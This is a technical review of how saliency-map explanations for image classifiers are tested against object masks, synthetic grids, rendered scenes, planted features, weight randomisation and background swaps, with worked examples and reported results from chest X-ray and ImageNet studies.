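CheXlocalize (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined the findings in chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and three others marked the same findings independently to show how closely experts agree. All seven methods did worse than the second group. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% lower. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which uses the same masks to test multimodal language models, treats the radiologists' scores as the ceiling. This is fairer than expecting a perfect score, because even experts disagree about where a hazy patch in a lung ends.

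The classifier detected medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, but the brightest pixel of the map was on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid could easily miss a thin tube that the network had used. Or the network might have inferred the tube from other signs that the patient was seriously ill. CheXlocalize can't distinguish between these explanations, since it measures only where the maps lie.

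*XBench* (2025) extends the comparison to seven models that match X-rays to text. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks at one hospital and tested them on the Stanford X-rays. The Grad-CAM peak was inside the radiologists' outline for 58% of the findings with the convolutional network and 38% with the vision transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists.

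Organs are in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a map can lie on the right organ while containing little information about the patient. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested for this by drawing a box around the brightest part of each map, then moving it to the centre, to a random place or a short distance away. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position succeeded every time at a lenient threshold. On the CheXlocalize masks, class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the best of the moved boxes for only two of eight findings. Radiologists beat the best moved box for four to seven findings, so the test can be passed. A map on the heart is therefore weak evidence that the network used the heart, because a network that relied on a hospital's markings could produce the same map.

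Qiu also built a map, PACE, by multiplying a class activation map by a second map that shows where the X-ray looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. The second map comes from a separate network trained without disease labels. In an exploratory analysis that matched the areas of the boxes, PACE overlapped better than Grad-CAM with the radiologists' boxes at strict thresholds. But it was the least faithful of the three maps when Qiu covered parts of the X-ray and measured the effect on the classifier. PACE may be good at finding disease, but it explains the classifier poorly, which is unsurprising because one of its two component maps comes from a network that plays no part in the classifier's decision.

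### When agreement with the mask is useful

Localisation scores are still useful when other evidence shows that the network relies on the object. If removing the background doesn't change a network's decisions but removing the object does, the mask is a reasonable ground truth for comparing saliency methods on that network. A method that puts most of its saliency on the background is then probably wrong. Using the same network for every method also ensures that differences in score come from the methods.

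A low object share can also help identify which networks to test further. In the example with 100 networks, only 36% of those with low shares relied on the background, so a low share alone isn't enough to reject a network. But testing the 50 networks with low shares would find 18 of the 20 that relied on the background, with half the work of testing all 100. This would miss shortcuts that barely change the average share, as in the horse example.

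Agreement with the mask matters most when people use the map to find something. If a radiologist needs to know where to look for a collapsed lung, a map that points there is useful however the classifier reached its decision. PACE could be valuable for this, as long as nobody presents it as explaining that decision.

Using a map to decide whether to trust a prediction is a different matter. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network, using X-rays from the hospital that provided the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision, they calculated the ratio of saliency on the chest to the amount expected by chance. They used the whole chest because a new patient's X-ray has no mask of the disease. A map that highlights the wrong part of a lung could therefore still score well.

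This ratio was almost useless for detecting errors. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the largest confidence margin reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most saliency on the chest reduced it only to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting by saliency raised the false-alarm rate slightly, from 64% to 65%. Adding the ratio to a confidence-based error detector never improved its area under the ROC curve by more than about 0.01, even at the top of the confidence intervals.

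For some networks, part of the reason is mathematical. If a network averages its last feature maps and then applies a linear layer, the class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j M^c_{ij},$$

where $M^c$ is the class activation map before negative values are removed, $Z$ is the number of cells, and $b_c$ is a constant. The map is just the score divided among the cells. It shows where the score came from, but a strong map can't independently confirm a high score. Radiologists who compare the map with the X-ray themselves might still notice errors that a ratio misses. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians, however, in which showing explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model.

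### Training for localisation

If localisation is desirable, networks can be trained for it. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Saliency-R1* with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They collected 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the picture needed for the answer. During training, the model received one reward for a correct answer, another for using the right format, and a third equal to the share of its saliency inside the box.

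The share of saliency inside the box rose from 19% to 30%, and the pointing-game score rose from 24% to 39%. The saliency reward probably explains only part of this, because a comparison model trained without it reached 25% and 33%. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher with the saliency reward than without it. Gong and colleagues also trained a version with only the saliency reward, and its average accuracy was just 0.6% below the full version's. Rewarding saliency in the right place seems to have also improved the answers on these tasks.

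But a network can also increase its object share without relying more on the object. Suppose a network scores the photograph of the ship, with one unit of ship $s$ and three units of water $w$, as

$$S_{\text{ship}} = \tfrac{8}{3}w + 2s.$$

The score is 10. The gradient is 2.67 for water and 2 for the ship, so the ship's share of the gradient is 43%. If training changes the formula to

$$S_{\text{ship}} = 8\min(w, 1) + 2s,$$

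the score is still 10, but slight changes to the water no longer affect it, and the ship's share rises to 100%. Removing all the water lowers the score by 8 in both cases. A reward for saliency on the ship would treat this as a complete success, although the network would still fail on ships in dry dock.

Gong and colleagues' maps have a similar gap. They count only the direct contribution of each image patch to the output, partly because this is fast enough to compute during training. But patches in a transformer exchange information, so a patch on the object can also carry information about the background. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their maps may not be the most faithful available, and argue that indirect contributions are small compared with direct ones. Training that rewards only the direct contributions could make the indirect ones more important, even if they are small in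 the original model. The deletion and insertion tests in their main results compare saliency methods on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model, and don't show whether the maps remain faithful after training.

The experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the problem is real, because training that moved saliency onto the pasted clothing barely improved accuracy once the misleading cues stopped matching the labels. Gong and colleagues' accuracy gains are compatible with this result, because they come from ordinary benchmarks, where background cues may still help. Once a saliency method has been used to train a network for localisation, the object share it gives is no longer good evidence of what the network uses. A saliency method not used in training is a better check, and measuring accuracy after changing the background is better still.

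## Can the right answer be fixed in advance?

On an ordinary photograph, a saliency map that misses the object could still be right, because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Some researchers therefore build the pictures, the labels or the network, so they know where the useful pixels are and can count saliency anywhere else as an error. However, some of these designs need artificial pictures, some need a modified network, and others plant evidence that the network could use but may ignore.

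### Four photographs in a grid

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, started from an existing test called the grid pointing game. It has four steps:

1. Choose photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence.
2. Tile four of them, each from a different class, into a 2 × 2 grid.
3. Run the network on the whole grid and make a saliency map for the class of one tile.
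4. Calculate what fraction of the positive saliency lies in that tile.

The score is the object share, computed with the tile as the mask. The chance level is 0.25 in every grid, so large objects can't inflate the score. A blob in the middle of the grid also scores 0.25, because it covers the four tiles equally.

However, the network processes the whole grid, so other tiles can influence the class score. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dog breeds in opposite corners. The second dog affects the score for the first dog's breed, presumably because the two look alike, so saliency on the second dog may be correct.

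Their own test, DiFull, removes this possibility. It runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each one its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns features into class scores. The score for one tile then can't depend on the other three, so any saliency on them is an error. Rao and colleagues also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not it affected the score.

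The tests used a VGG11 and a ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method for each test. In the grid pointing game, Grad-CAM did well, while methods that use the gradient at the pixels did badly, with positive saliency nearly as likely to fall outside the right tile as inside it. On DiFull, the gradient methods were almost perfect, and Grad-CAM did worse than before because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. Occlusion also did well on DiFull, but RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, did badly on both tests.

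The gradient methods were almost certain to pass DiFull, because the gradient is zero wherever a change can't affect the score. Their result shows that they don't highlight pixels that are disconnected from the score, but it doesn't show that they highlight the right pixels within a tile. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't check this.

A small example shows why Grad-CAM fails. Shrink each tile to a single cell, and suppose that one feature map $A$ detects dogs. There are dogs in the top-left and bottom-right tiles, and the class score $S$ depends only on the top-left tile:

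$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the four cells and multiplies the whole feature map by the result, 0.25. Both dogs get 0.25, so half of the saliency is on a dog that can't affect the score. Input×Gradient, applied to the same feature map, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and puts all the saliency on the correct dog.

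This failure comes partly from the modified network. An ordinary ResNet-18 averages each feature map over the whole picture before its last layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. DiFull is therefore weak evidence against Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet, but better evidence against it on networks whose last layers treat parts of the picture differently.

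Rao and colleagues also found that much of the difference between methods comes from the layer at which they are applied. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than tracing the score back to the pixels. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the actual picture. When Rao and colleagues applied it and Input×Gradient to the last convolutional layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM in the grid pointing game. Blurring can also improve maps made at the pixels. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM after its pixel-level maps were smoothed with a blur 257 pixels wide, although that is more than half the width of the 448-pixel grid. The blur also helped Input×Gradient on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18. The likely reason is batch normalisation, which recentres the values inside a network, because the benefit also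 disappeared in a VGG11 that included it.

An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covers seven convolutional networks and adds LRP, which scored highly in the grid pointing game at every layer. This result needs caution because the score counts only positive saliency and the LRP rule used favours positive contributions. Other LRP rules can give very different scores. LRP could also fail DiFull, because its maps depend on how the network is written. Someone could write a network with identical outputs in which LRP passes saliency into a disconnected tile.

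### Questions about rendered scenes

In CLEVR-XAI, a question determines which object matters. Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple shapes at random positions on a grey surface. The dataset has 39,761 questions with one target object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The masks need no annotators because Arras and colleagues rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in its own colour, which gives the exact outline.

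The test used a Relation Network, which compares pairs of locations in the picture in light of the question. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For questions it got right, the table gives the average object share for six of the methods, first with only the target in the mask and then with every object in the scene.

| Method | Target object | All objects |
|---|---|---|
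| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Guided Backprop computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM, which often scores highest on natural photographs, comes last here. Arras and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM averaging the gradient, which fits the results from the grids. The Relation Network doesn't average its feature maps before comparing locations, so the gradient varies from place to place, and Grad-CAM's averaging removes that variation. Object size also matters, as Grad-CAM's share rises to 0.29 on large targets.

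The artificial scenes may make some methods look better than they are. Integrated Gradients multiplies its result by the difference between each pixel and the baseline image. With a grey baseline, this difference is almost zero on the grey surface, so the background gets almost no saliency whatever the network does. With a black baseline, the share of saliency on the target drops from 0.71 to 0.27. Few real photographs have a background that matches a plain baseline so closely.

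Arras and colleagues used the masks to choose each method's settings and how to combine its colour channels. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend.

The network may also use more than the target. The target's shadow, which the mask leaves out, could help to identify its shape. Arras and colleagues checked this by looking separately at questions about colour, whose answer is visible only on the object. The scores barely changed (LRP's share was 0.87), so shadows are probably not a large problem.

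Harder questions have no single correct mask. To count the objects to the left of a grey cube, a network has to find the cube and then the objects beside it. Arras and colleagues made several masks for such questions. The narrowest covered only the objects that a question singles out, and the broadest covered every object used in any step of the reasoning. LRP's share was 0.82 with the narrowest mask and 0.91 with the broadest.

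According to an overview by Nishankar and colleagues, the grid tests and CLEVR-XAI covered only convolutional networks. FunnyBirds, another benchmark with synthetic pictures, also covered the original vision transformer. None of the three covered newer designs such as EfficientViT, for which Grad-CAM did badly on natural photographs.

### Planted evidence

Researchers can also paste objects into ordinary photographs and control how useful those objects are to a network. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built the BAM benchmark by pasting 10 kinds of object into 10 kinds of scene, in every combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 pictures. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network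 still reached 95.5%. A good saliency method should therefore put much more saliency on the objects for the first network than for the second.

This comparison requires knowing only which network relies more on an object, not exactly how much saliency the object should get. Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Yang and Kim also compared maps for the same network with and without a pasted object. In one test, they altered a dog's pixels so that adding the dog hardly changed the network's output. Most methods still put much more saliency on the dog in over 80% of the pictures. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, although the plain gradient had done poorly in the comparison between the two networks.

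Grad-CAM's success here doesn't necessarily contradict its failure on CLEVR-XAI. A ResNet-50 averages its feature maps before the last layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm on this kind of network.

Planted evidence is a reliable answer only if the network uses it. In another experiment, Yang and Kim put a dog in every picture of a bamboo forest and in no other scene. When they removed the dog, accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%. The network had learned to use the dog, but it still recognised most of the forests without it, so it is hard to tell how much saliency the dog should get in any one picture.

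In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) examined an earlier dataset in which the background always revealed whether the animal was a dog or a bird. A network trained on it was accurate when only the animal was visible and when only the background was visible, so a saliency map that highlighted either could be right.

Their solution is to make the original evidence useless. They took photographs of two bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds could predict them. They then altered part of every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. If the original label survives with probability $r$, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

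$$p^* = \max(r, 1 - r).$$

With random labels, $r$ and the limit are both 0.5, so a network that is right 95% of the time must be using the alteration.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. Almost all of the saliency should have been in the altered region, but none of the five methods consistently put it there. The best was SHAP, which hides many combinations of regions to estimate what each one contributes. It put 69% of its saliency in the altered region, which covered 40% of the picture on average. That is about halfway between chance and a perfect score, since (0.69 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.48. As accuracy rose during training, the networks relied more on the alteration, but for most methods the share of saliency in the altered region hardly changed or moved erratically.

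A missing watermark can also be evidence. If watermarks appear only in positive pictures, the network can recognise a negative picture by its empty corner, so saliency there is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count saliency in the same region as correct for both labels. When one label's watermark is at the top and the other's is at the bottom, that region includes both places. The saliency methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence mattered.

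Nobody would deploy a network trained on random labels, and a method that finds a watermark may be worse at finding a ship's hull. This design is therefore probably most useful as a preliminary test. Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then testing whether the planned saliency method finds it.

Baer's toolkit for time series applies the same idea. It adds a pattern to background noise and records the pattern's position as a mask. Baer warns that the generation process can leave unintended clues elsewhere. For example, suppose one class has a pulse of height 3 lasting 30 of 100 time steps, and the other oscillates around zero. If preprocessing shifts every series to a mean of zero, the pulse pushes the other 70 steps down by 0.9, so a network can identify the class from the background. Saliency there would be correct, but it would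 be scored as an error because it falls outside the mask. Baer also mentions a 2025 criticism that such tests don't reflect the decision boundary a network has learned.

*Constructing Adversarial Examples to Investigate the Plausibility of Explanations in Deep Audio and Image Classifiers* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022) used adversarial perturbations to fix the right answer in advance without training a new network. Because the perturbations changed the label, the researchers knew which parts of the input had caused the change. They then checked whether explanation methods highlighted those parts, and found that the methods often did not.

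This design keeps the original network and most of the original picture. But a region that caused the label to change may not account for most of the new label's score. Suppose the rest of the picture contributes 6 points to the score for "airliner", and a perturbation in one corner adds 4, which is enough to change the label to "airliner". A map that divides up the whole score of 10 should put only 40% of its saliency in the corner, while a map that explains the difference between the two pictures should put all of it there. Comparing the maps from before and after the perturbation would be fairer than expecting the second map to lie entirely in the perturbed region.

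### A block with no information

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST, a dataset that tests whether gradients highlight places where there is no evidence. Each picture has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other always contains the same pattern, a square with diagonal lines, so it gives no information about the label.

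Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy on these pictures, and blanking out the uninformative block almost never changed a prediction. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks, whereas the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted only the digit.

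They also proved that it occurs in a simplified setting. Each input has $d$ positions, with the signal at a random position in the first half and only noise in the second half. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they showed that at least one solution that separates the classes by the widest margin has a gradient that is equally large at every position in the first half and zero in the second. With 10 positions, the gradient is spread equally over five of them, so only 20% of it is at the position that contains the signal, compared with 10% by chance.

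The simplest function with this property adds up the first five positions, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$. If the signal is at position 3 and the other positions are zero, the score comes entirely from position 3. But the same small change at any of the five positions would change the score equally, so the gradient is the same for all of them. The gradient correctly describes how the function responds to small changes, but it doesn't show where the evidence is in this picture.

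The same thing could happen with ordinary photographs, because objects appear in different places in different pictures. A network that can recognise a ship anywhere may have a gradient over empty sea, even if it doesn't use the sea as evidence. BlockMNIST doesn't show how common this is, since its pictures are far simpler than photographs. But on two sets of natural images, Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of standard ResNets were a poor guide to the useful pixels. When they kept less than 40% of the pixels, new networks trained on only the pixels with the largest gradients were less accurate than networks trained on the same number of pixels with the smallest gradients.

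### Scrambling the weights

Another test works on any picture with a mask. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the last layer to the first, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Replacing all the weights erases everything the network learned, so if the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

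The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backprop maps stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient were in between. Many of their values changed sign, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several groups of layers had been scrambled.

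Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. On handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit, although the network had learned no connection between the digit's shape and its label.

Earlier work measured how similar saliency maps were before and after a network's weights were scrambled. An evaluator with masks can compare the object share before and after scrambling instead. Suppose a method has an object share of 0.65 on a trained network and 0.60 after scrambling, with a chance level of 0.20. The method keeps 0.40 of its 0.45 advantage over chance, so nearly all of that advantage comes from the image and the saliency method. If the share falls to 0.22 instead, the score depends on what the network has learned. Input×Gradient on handwritten digits is an extreme case of the first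 result. It multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the saliency is zero wherever the background is exactly zero, and the object share is 1 with any weights.

Scrambling the network's weights can change a saliency map without changing the share of saliency that falls on the object. If the saliency moves from a dog's head to its tail, for example, the share on the dog stays the same. The share isn't informative about the network in that picture, so an unchanged share doesn't show that the saliency method ignores the weights.

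The randomisation checks and CLEVR-XAI give conflicting results for several methods. Guided Backprop fails the checks and Grad-CAM passes them, but on CLEVR-XAI Guided Backprop has a much higher object share than Grad-CAM. Arras and colleagues argue that the randomisation checks are too far removed from the actual prediction, because they compare the network with a different one.

The number of objects in the picture may explain part of the disagreement. When a photograph contains a single bird, an edge detector and a good saliency method will both highlight the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted that object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Similarly, on CLEVR-XAI, 81% (0.58/0.72) of the saliency that Guided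 Backprop put on objects was on the target, whereas an edge detector would have divided it among all the objects in the scene. Guided Backprop may therefore depend on the network more than the original check suggested, but this is hard to see in pictures of single objects.

Passing the check does not by itself show that a saliency map highlights what the model uses. A method that produced a new map of random numbers every time would also pass, and its object share would be at chance level both before and after the weights were scrambled. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a new transformer, HiT, and found that its maps changed a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses.

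## Can masks test the decision without a saliency map?

Researchers can test a network's decision without a saliency map by altering only the object or only the background. Their conclusion about the same network can change depending on whether they use noise, grey paint or a new background.

### Noise on the object or the background

Moayeri and colleagues ran such a test on their RIVAL10 dataset. For each picture $x$, they drew a random number for every colour value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. They added this noise $n$ to the object in one copy and to the background in another:

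$$x_{\text{fg}} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad x_{\text{bg}} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot (1 - m))$$

The mask $m$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and clipping keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. Each network had ten trials per picture at each of seven equally spaced noise levels, from $\sigma$ = 30/255 to 210/255, or roughly 350,000 trials over about 5,000 test pictures.

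Moayeri and colleagues chose added noise to preserve the content of the image. The lowest noise level does this, since a mid-grey value almost never reaches 0 or 1. At the highest level, about 54% of mid-grey values reach one of these limits, which removes much of the content.

The networks included ResNets and vision transformers. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer to recognise the ten RIVAL10 classes. All of the networks labelled more than 90% of the clean pictures correctly. But some of the test pictures had been in the networks' original training data, and a network might use the background differently in pictures it wasn't trained on.

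### Relative foreground sensitivity

Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ their mean. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}.$$

If accuracy is 0.6 with noise on the object and 0.8 with noise on the background, the mean is 0.7 and the RFS is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. The denominator, 0.6, is the largest gap possible with that mean. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so two accuracies with a mean of 0.7 are furthest apart at 1.0 and 0.4. Dividing by this limit makes scores comparable between networks that tolerate noise well and networks that don't.

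| Accuracy, noise on object | Accuracy, noise on background | Largest possible gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

When noise hardly affects the network, as in the fourth row, a gap of one percentage point gives the same RFS as a gap of 20 points in the first row. With 5,000 pictures, the margin of error for the RFS could be as large as 0.15 in the fourth row, compared with about 0.03 in the first. In the last row, noise on the object has reduced the network to guessing among ten classes, yet the RFS is well below 1. It is best to report the two accuracies along with the RFS.

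Weak noise can also miss a dependence altogether, which is a good reason to test several noise levels. The imagined ship network from the first section still labels a picture correctly if either half the ship or half the water disappears, so both accuracies are 1 and the RFS is 0/0. Removing the whole ship leaves the label unchanged, but removing all the water changes it, so the RFS is then −1.

### Differences between networks and classes

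Every type of network that Moayeri and colleagues tested was, on average, more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background, but the size of the difference varied widely. Contrastive training tended to lower the RFS of both ResNets and transformers. It teaches a network to give matching inputs similar features, such as two altered copies of a photograph in SimCLR or a photograph and its caption in CLIP. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of all.

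Transformers were more robust to noise overall, and their RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while the RFS of ResNets stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention away from a corrupted background. The RFS formula may account for part of the rise, because it exaggerates small differences when accuracy is close to 1, as it tends to be at low noise levels. Among the transformers, DeiTs had a much lower RFS than standard ViTs. DeiTs are trained on heavily altered copies of ImageNet images, which Moayeri and colleagues think makes them more sensitive to backgrounds. But the ViTs were trained on a much larger dataset, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

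Results also depended heavily on the class. Moayeri and colleagues calculated a version of RFS for single pictures, using the probability of the true class instead of accuracy. Many of these scores were negative for ships. The paper is inconsistent about which other class stands out, naming cats in the text but birds in a figure caption and in the analysis of saliency maps. ViTs were the exception, with high scores for every class shown.

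Moayeri and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object masks to a similar degree across networks. They tried four other ways of scoring the maps, but these didn't separate the networks consistently either. The adversarially trained ResNets even had relatively well-aligned maps, despite having the lowest RFS.

### Unequal regions

If every pixel gets the same amount of noise, the larger region gets more noise in total. The 50-pixel disc from the earlier examples covers 7,854 pixels and leaves 42,322 for the background. The ℓ2 norm of the noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is 2.3 times as large on the background. A network might do worse with background noise just because there is more of it.

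Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same ℓ2 norm in both regions, at eight levels from 25 to 200. The trends were nearly identical, although the differences between classes were slightly smaller. This control has the opposite bias. At a norm of 50, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.33 per colour value on the disc but only 0.14 on the background, so a small object becomes much harder to recognise. Region size biases both versions, but this bias is unlikely to explain a result that appears in both.

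Random noise is also a poor test of the worst case, because an attacker who computes a perturbation for one region can do far more damage with much smaller changes.

### Backgrounds from other pictures

A researcher can also replace the background instead of corrupting it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They had no hand-drawn masks, so they used bounding boxes and GrabCut, and removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered pictures of the nine classes.

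| Test picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2% |
| Background with the object's silhouette in black | 55.8% |
| Background with the object's box filled by repeating the background | 43.6% |
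| Background with the object's box in black | 34.0% |

Networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40% to 50% accuracy on similar pictures. Random guessing would score 11%, so the background alone contains a lot of usable evidence.

Xiao and colleagues measure how much a network relies on the background by subtracting its accuracy on random-class backgrounds from its accuracy on same-class backgrounds, which here gives 14.3 percentage points. Subtracting from its accuracy on the original pictures instead would give 20.7 points, but accuracy falls by 6.4 points even when the new background comes from the right class. Rough edges and traces of the old background probably cause much of that drop.

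A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points. To find out why, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on more finely divided classes, which reduced the gap by just 2.3 points, and on more pictures, which hardly reduced it. They left the difference unexplained. In a smaller experiment, training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures from 53.6% to 71.5%, but lowered accuracy on the original pictures from 86.0% to 73.2%, presumably because the network no longer used evidence that helped on those pictures.

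Replacing the background with black lowers accuracy less than replacing it with a random background. Black removes the evidence in the background, while a forest behind a fish adds evidence for the wrong answer. The two tests therefore measure different risks, and pictures of dry docks are a better test for someone worried that a model will misclassify ships in dry dock.

The best-known result from *Noise or Signal* is that 87.5% of the objects could be misclassified on an adversarially chosen background, meaning that at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, and it rises as more backgrounds are tried. The test set has 450 pictures per class, so each object has up to 3,600 possible backgrounds from the other eight classes. If each background independently had a 1 in 1,700 chance of causing this error, that would be enough to produce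 the 87.5%. But some backgrounds were much more effective than others. The most effective insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects.

Xiao and colleagues also report that a network trained on the smaller dataset needed the background for about 35% of the pictures, meaning that it was right on the original and wrong on a random background. For the network in the table, the figure must be between 20.7% and 24.4%, because accuracy fell by 20.7 points and only 3.7% of the originals were wrong. Even this may be too high, since the network probably failed on some objects because of a bad cut-out or a particularly misleading background.

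### What the edit leaves behind

Painting over an object doesn't remove its outline. In the table, the network did 22 points better with a black silhouette than with a black box, and 12 points better than with a box filled by repeating the background. Apparently it could recognise some objects by their shape, but the silhouette also leaves more of the background visible, so shape may not explain the whole difference. The filling matters too, since the network did 10 points better with the background-filled box than with the black one.

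Boxes leak information too, because their size and proportions depend on the object. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects on a black background, so it could not learn about real backgrounds. It still scored about 23% on pictures with the object's box removed, twice the chance level.

The same problem affects pictures with a grey background. Moayeri and colleagues found that greying the background harmed SimCLR and adversarially trained ResNets most, while transformers did well. When the researchers trained a new last layer on the grey pictures, only the transformers regained high accuracy. Every object in these pictures has an unnaturally sharp outline, which may help a network that is good at recognising shapes. Noise confined to one region also outlines the object, because it creates a border between noisy and clean pixels.

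Dilating the mask before removing the object hides the exact outline, and an inpainting program can then fill the hole with plausible background. *Corner Cases* (2025) does both and finds that the remaining background still contains cues to the label. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting because the program might have learned from its training data to put an insect in the hole in a picture of a flower.

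### Background swaps on newer models

Tests that swap the background need a control for the effect of the swap itself. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that match images to text on 23,176 pictures of birds placed on new backgrounds. They kept each bird at the same size and position, and measured how much the margin between the "waterbird" and "landbird" scores changed. Swapping land for water, or the reverse, moved the margin 1.39 to 1.67 times as much as swapping in another background of the same type. Even for the model with the highest ratio, a same-type swap had 60% of the effect of a swap between types. Without the same-type swaps, a reader could easily attribute the whole change to the difference between land and water.

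*LeVLJEPA* (2026) applies the ImageNet-9 test to a new image encoder trained with captions. The encoder's accuracy was 5.95 points lower on pictures with same-class backgrounds than on the originals, compared with drops of 6.57 and 7.03 points for two established training methods. The paper describes this as consistent with a greater focus on the object. But the same-class pictures are the control for cutting and pasting, so much of the difference could be due to how well each encoder handles the rough edges this leaves. The gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds would be better evidence of focus on the object.

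A network can also learn to hide the background. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained one network to produce a mask and a second, a ResNet-18, to classify what the mask keeps. They replaced the rest with noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the picture, because noise keeps the altered pictures closer to ordinary ones than blank patches do.

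To test the method, they used ImageNet-S masks to paste objects onto ten scenes, including a forest, a beach and a city.

| Network | Original ImageNet | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 70.2% | 57.2% |
| New network, whole picture | 69.8% | 57.3% |
| New network, masked picture | 68.0% | 60.0% |

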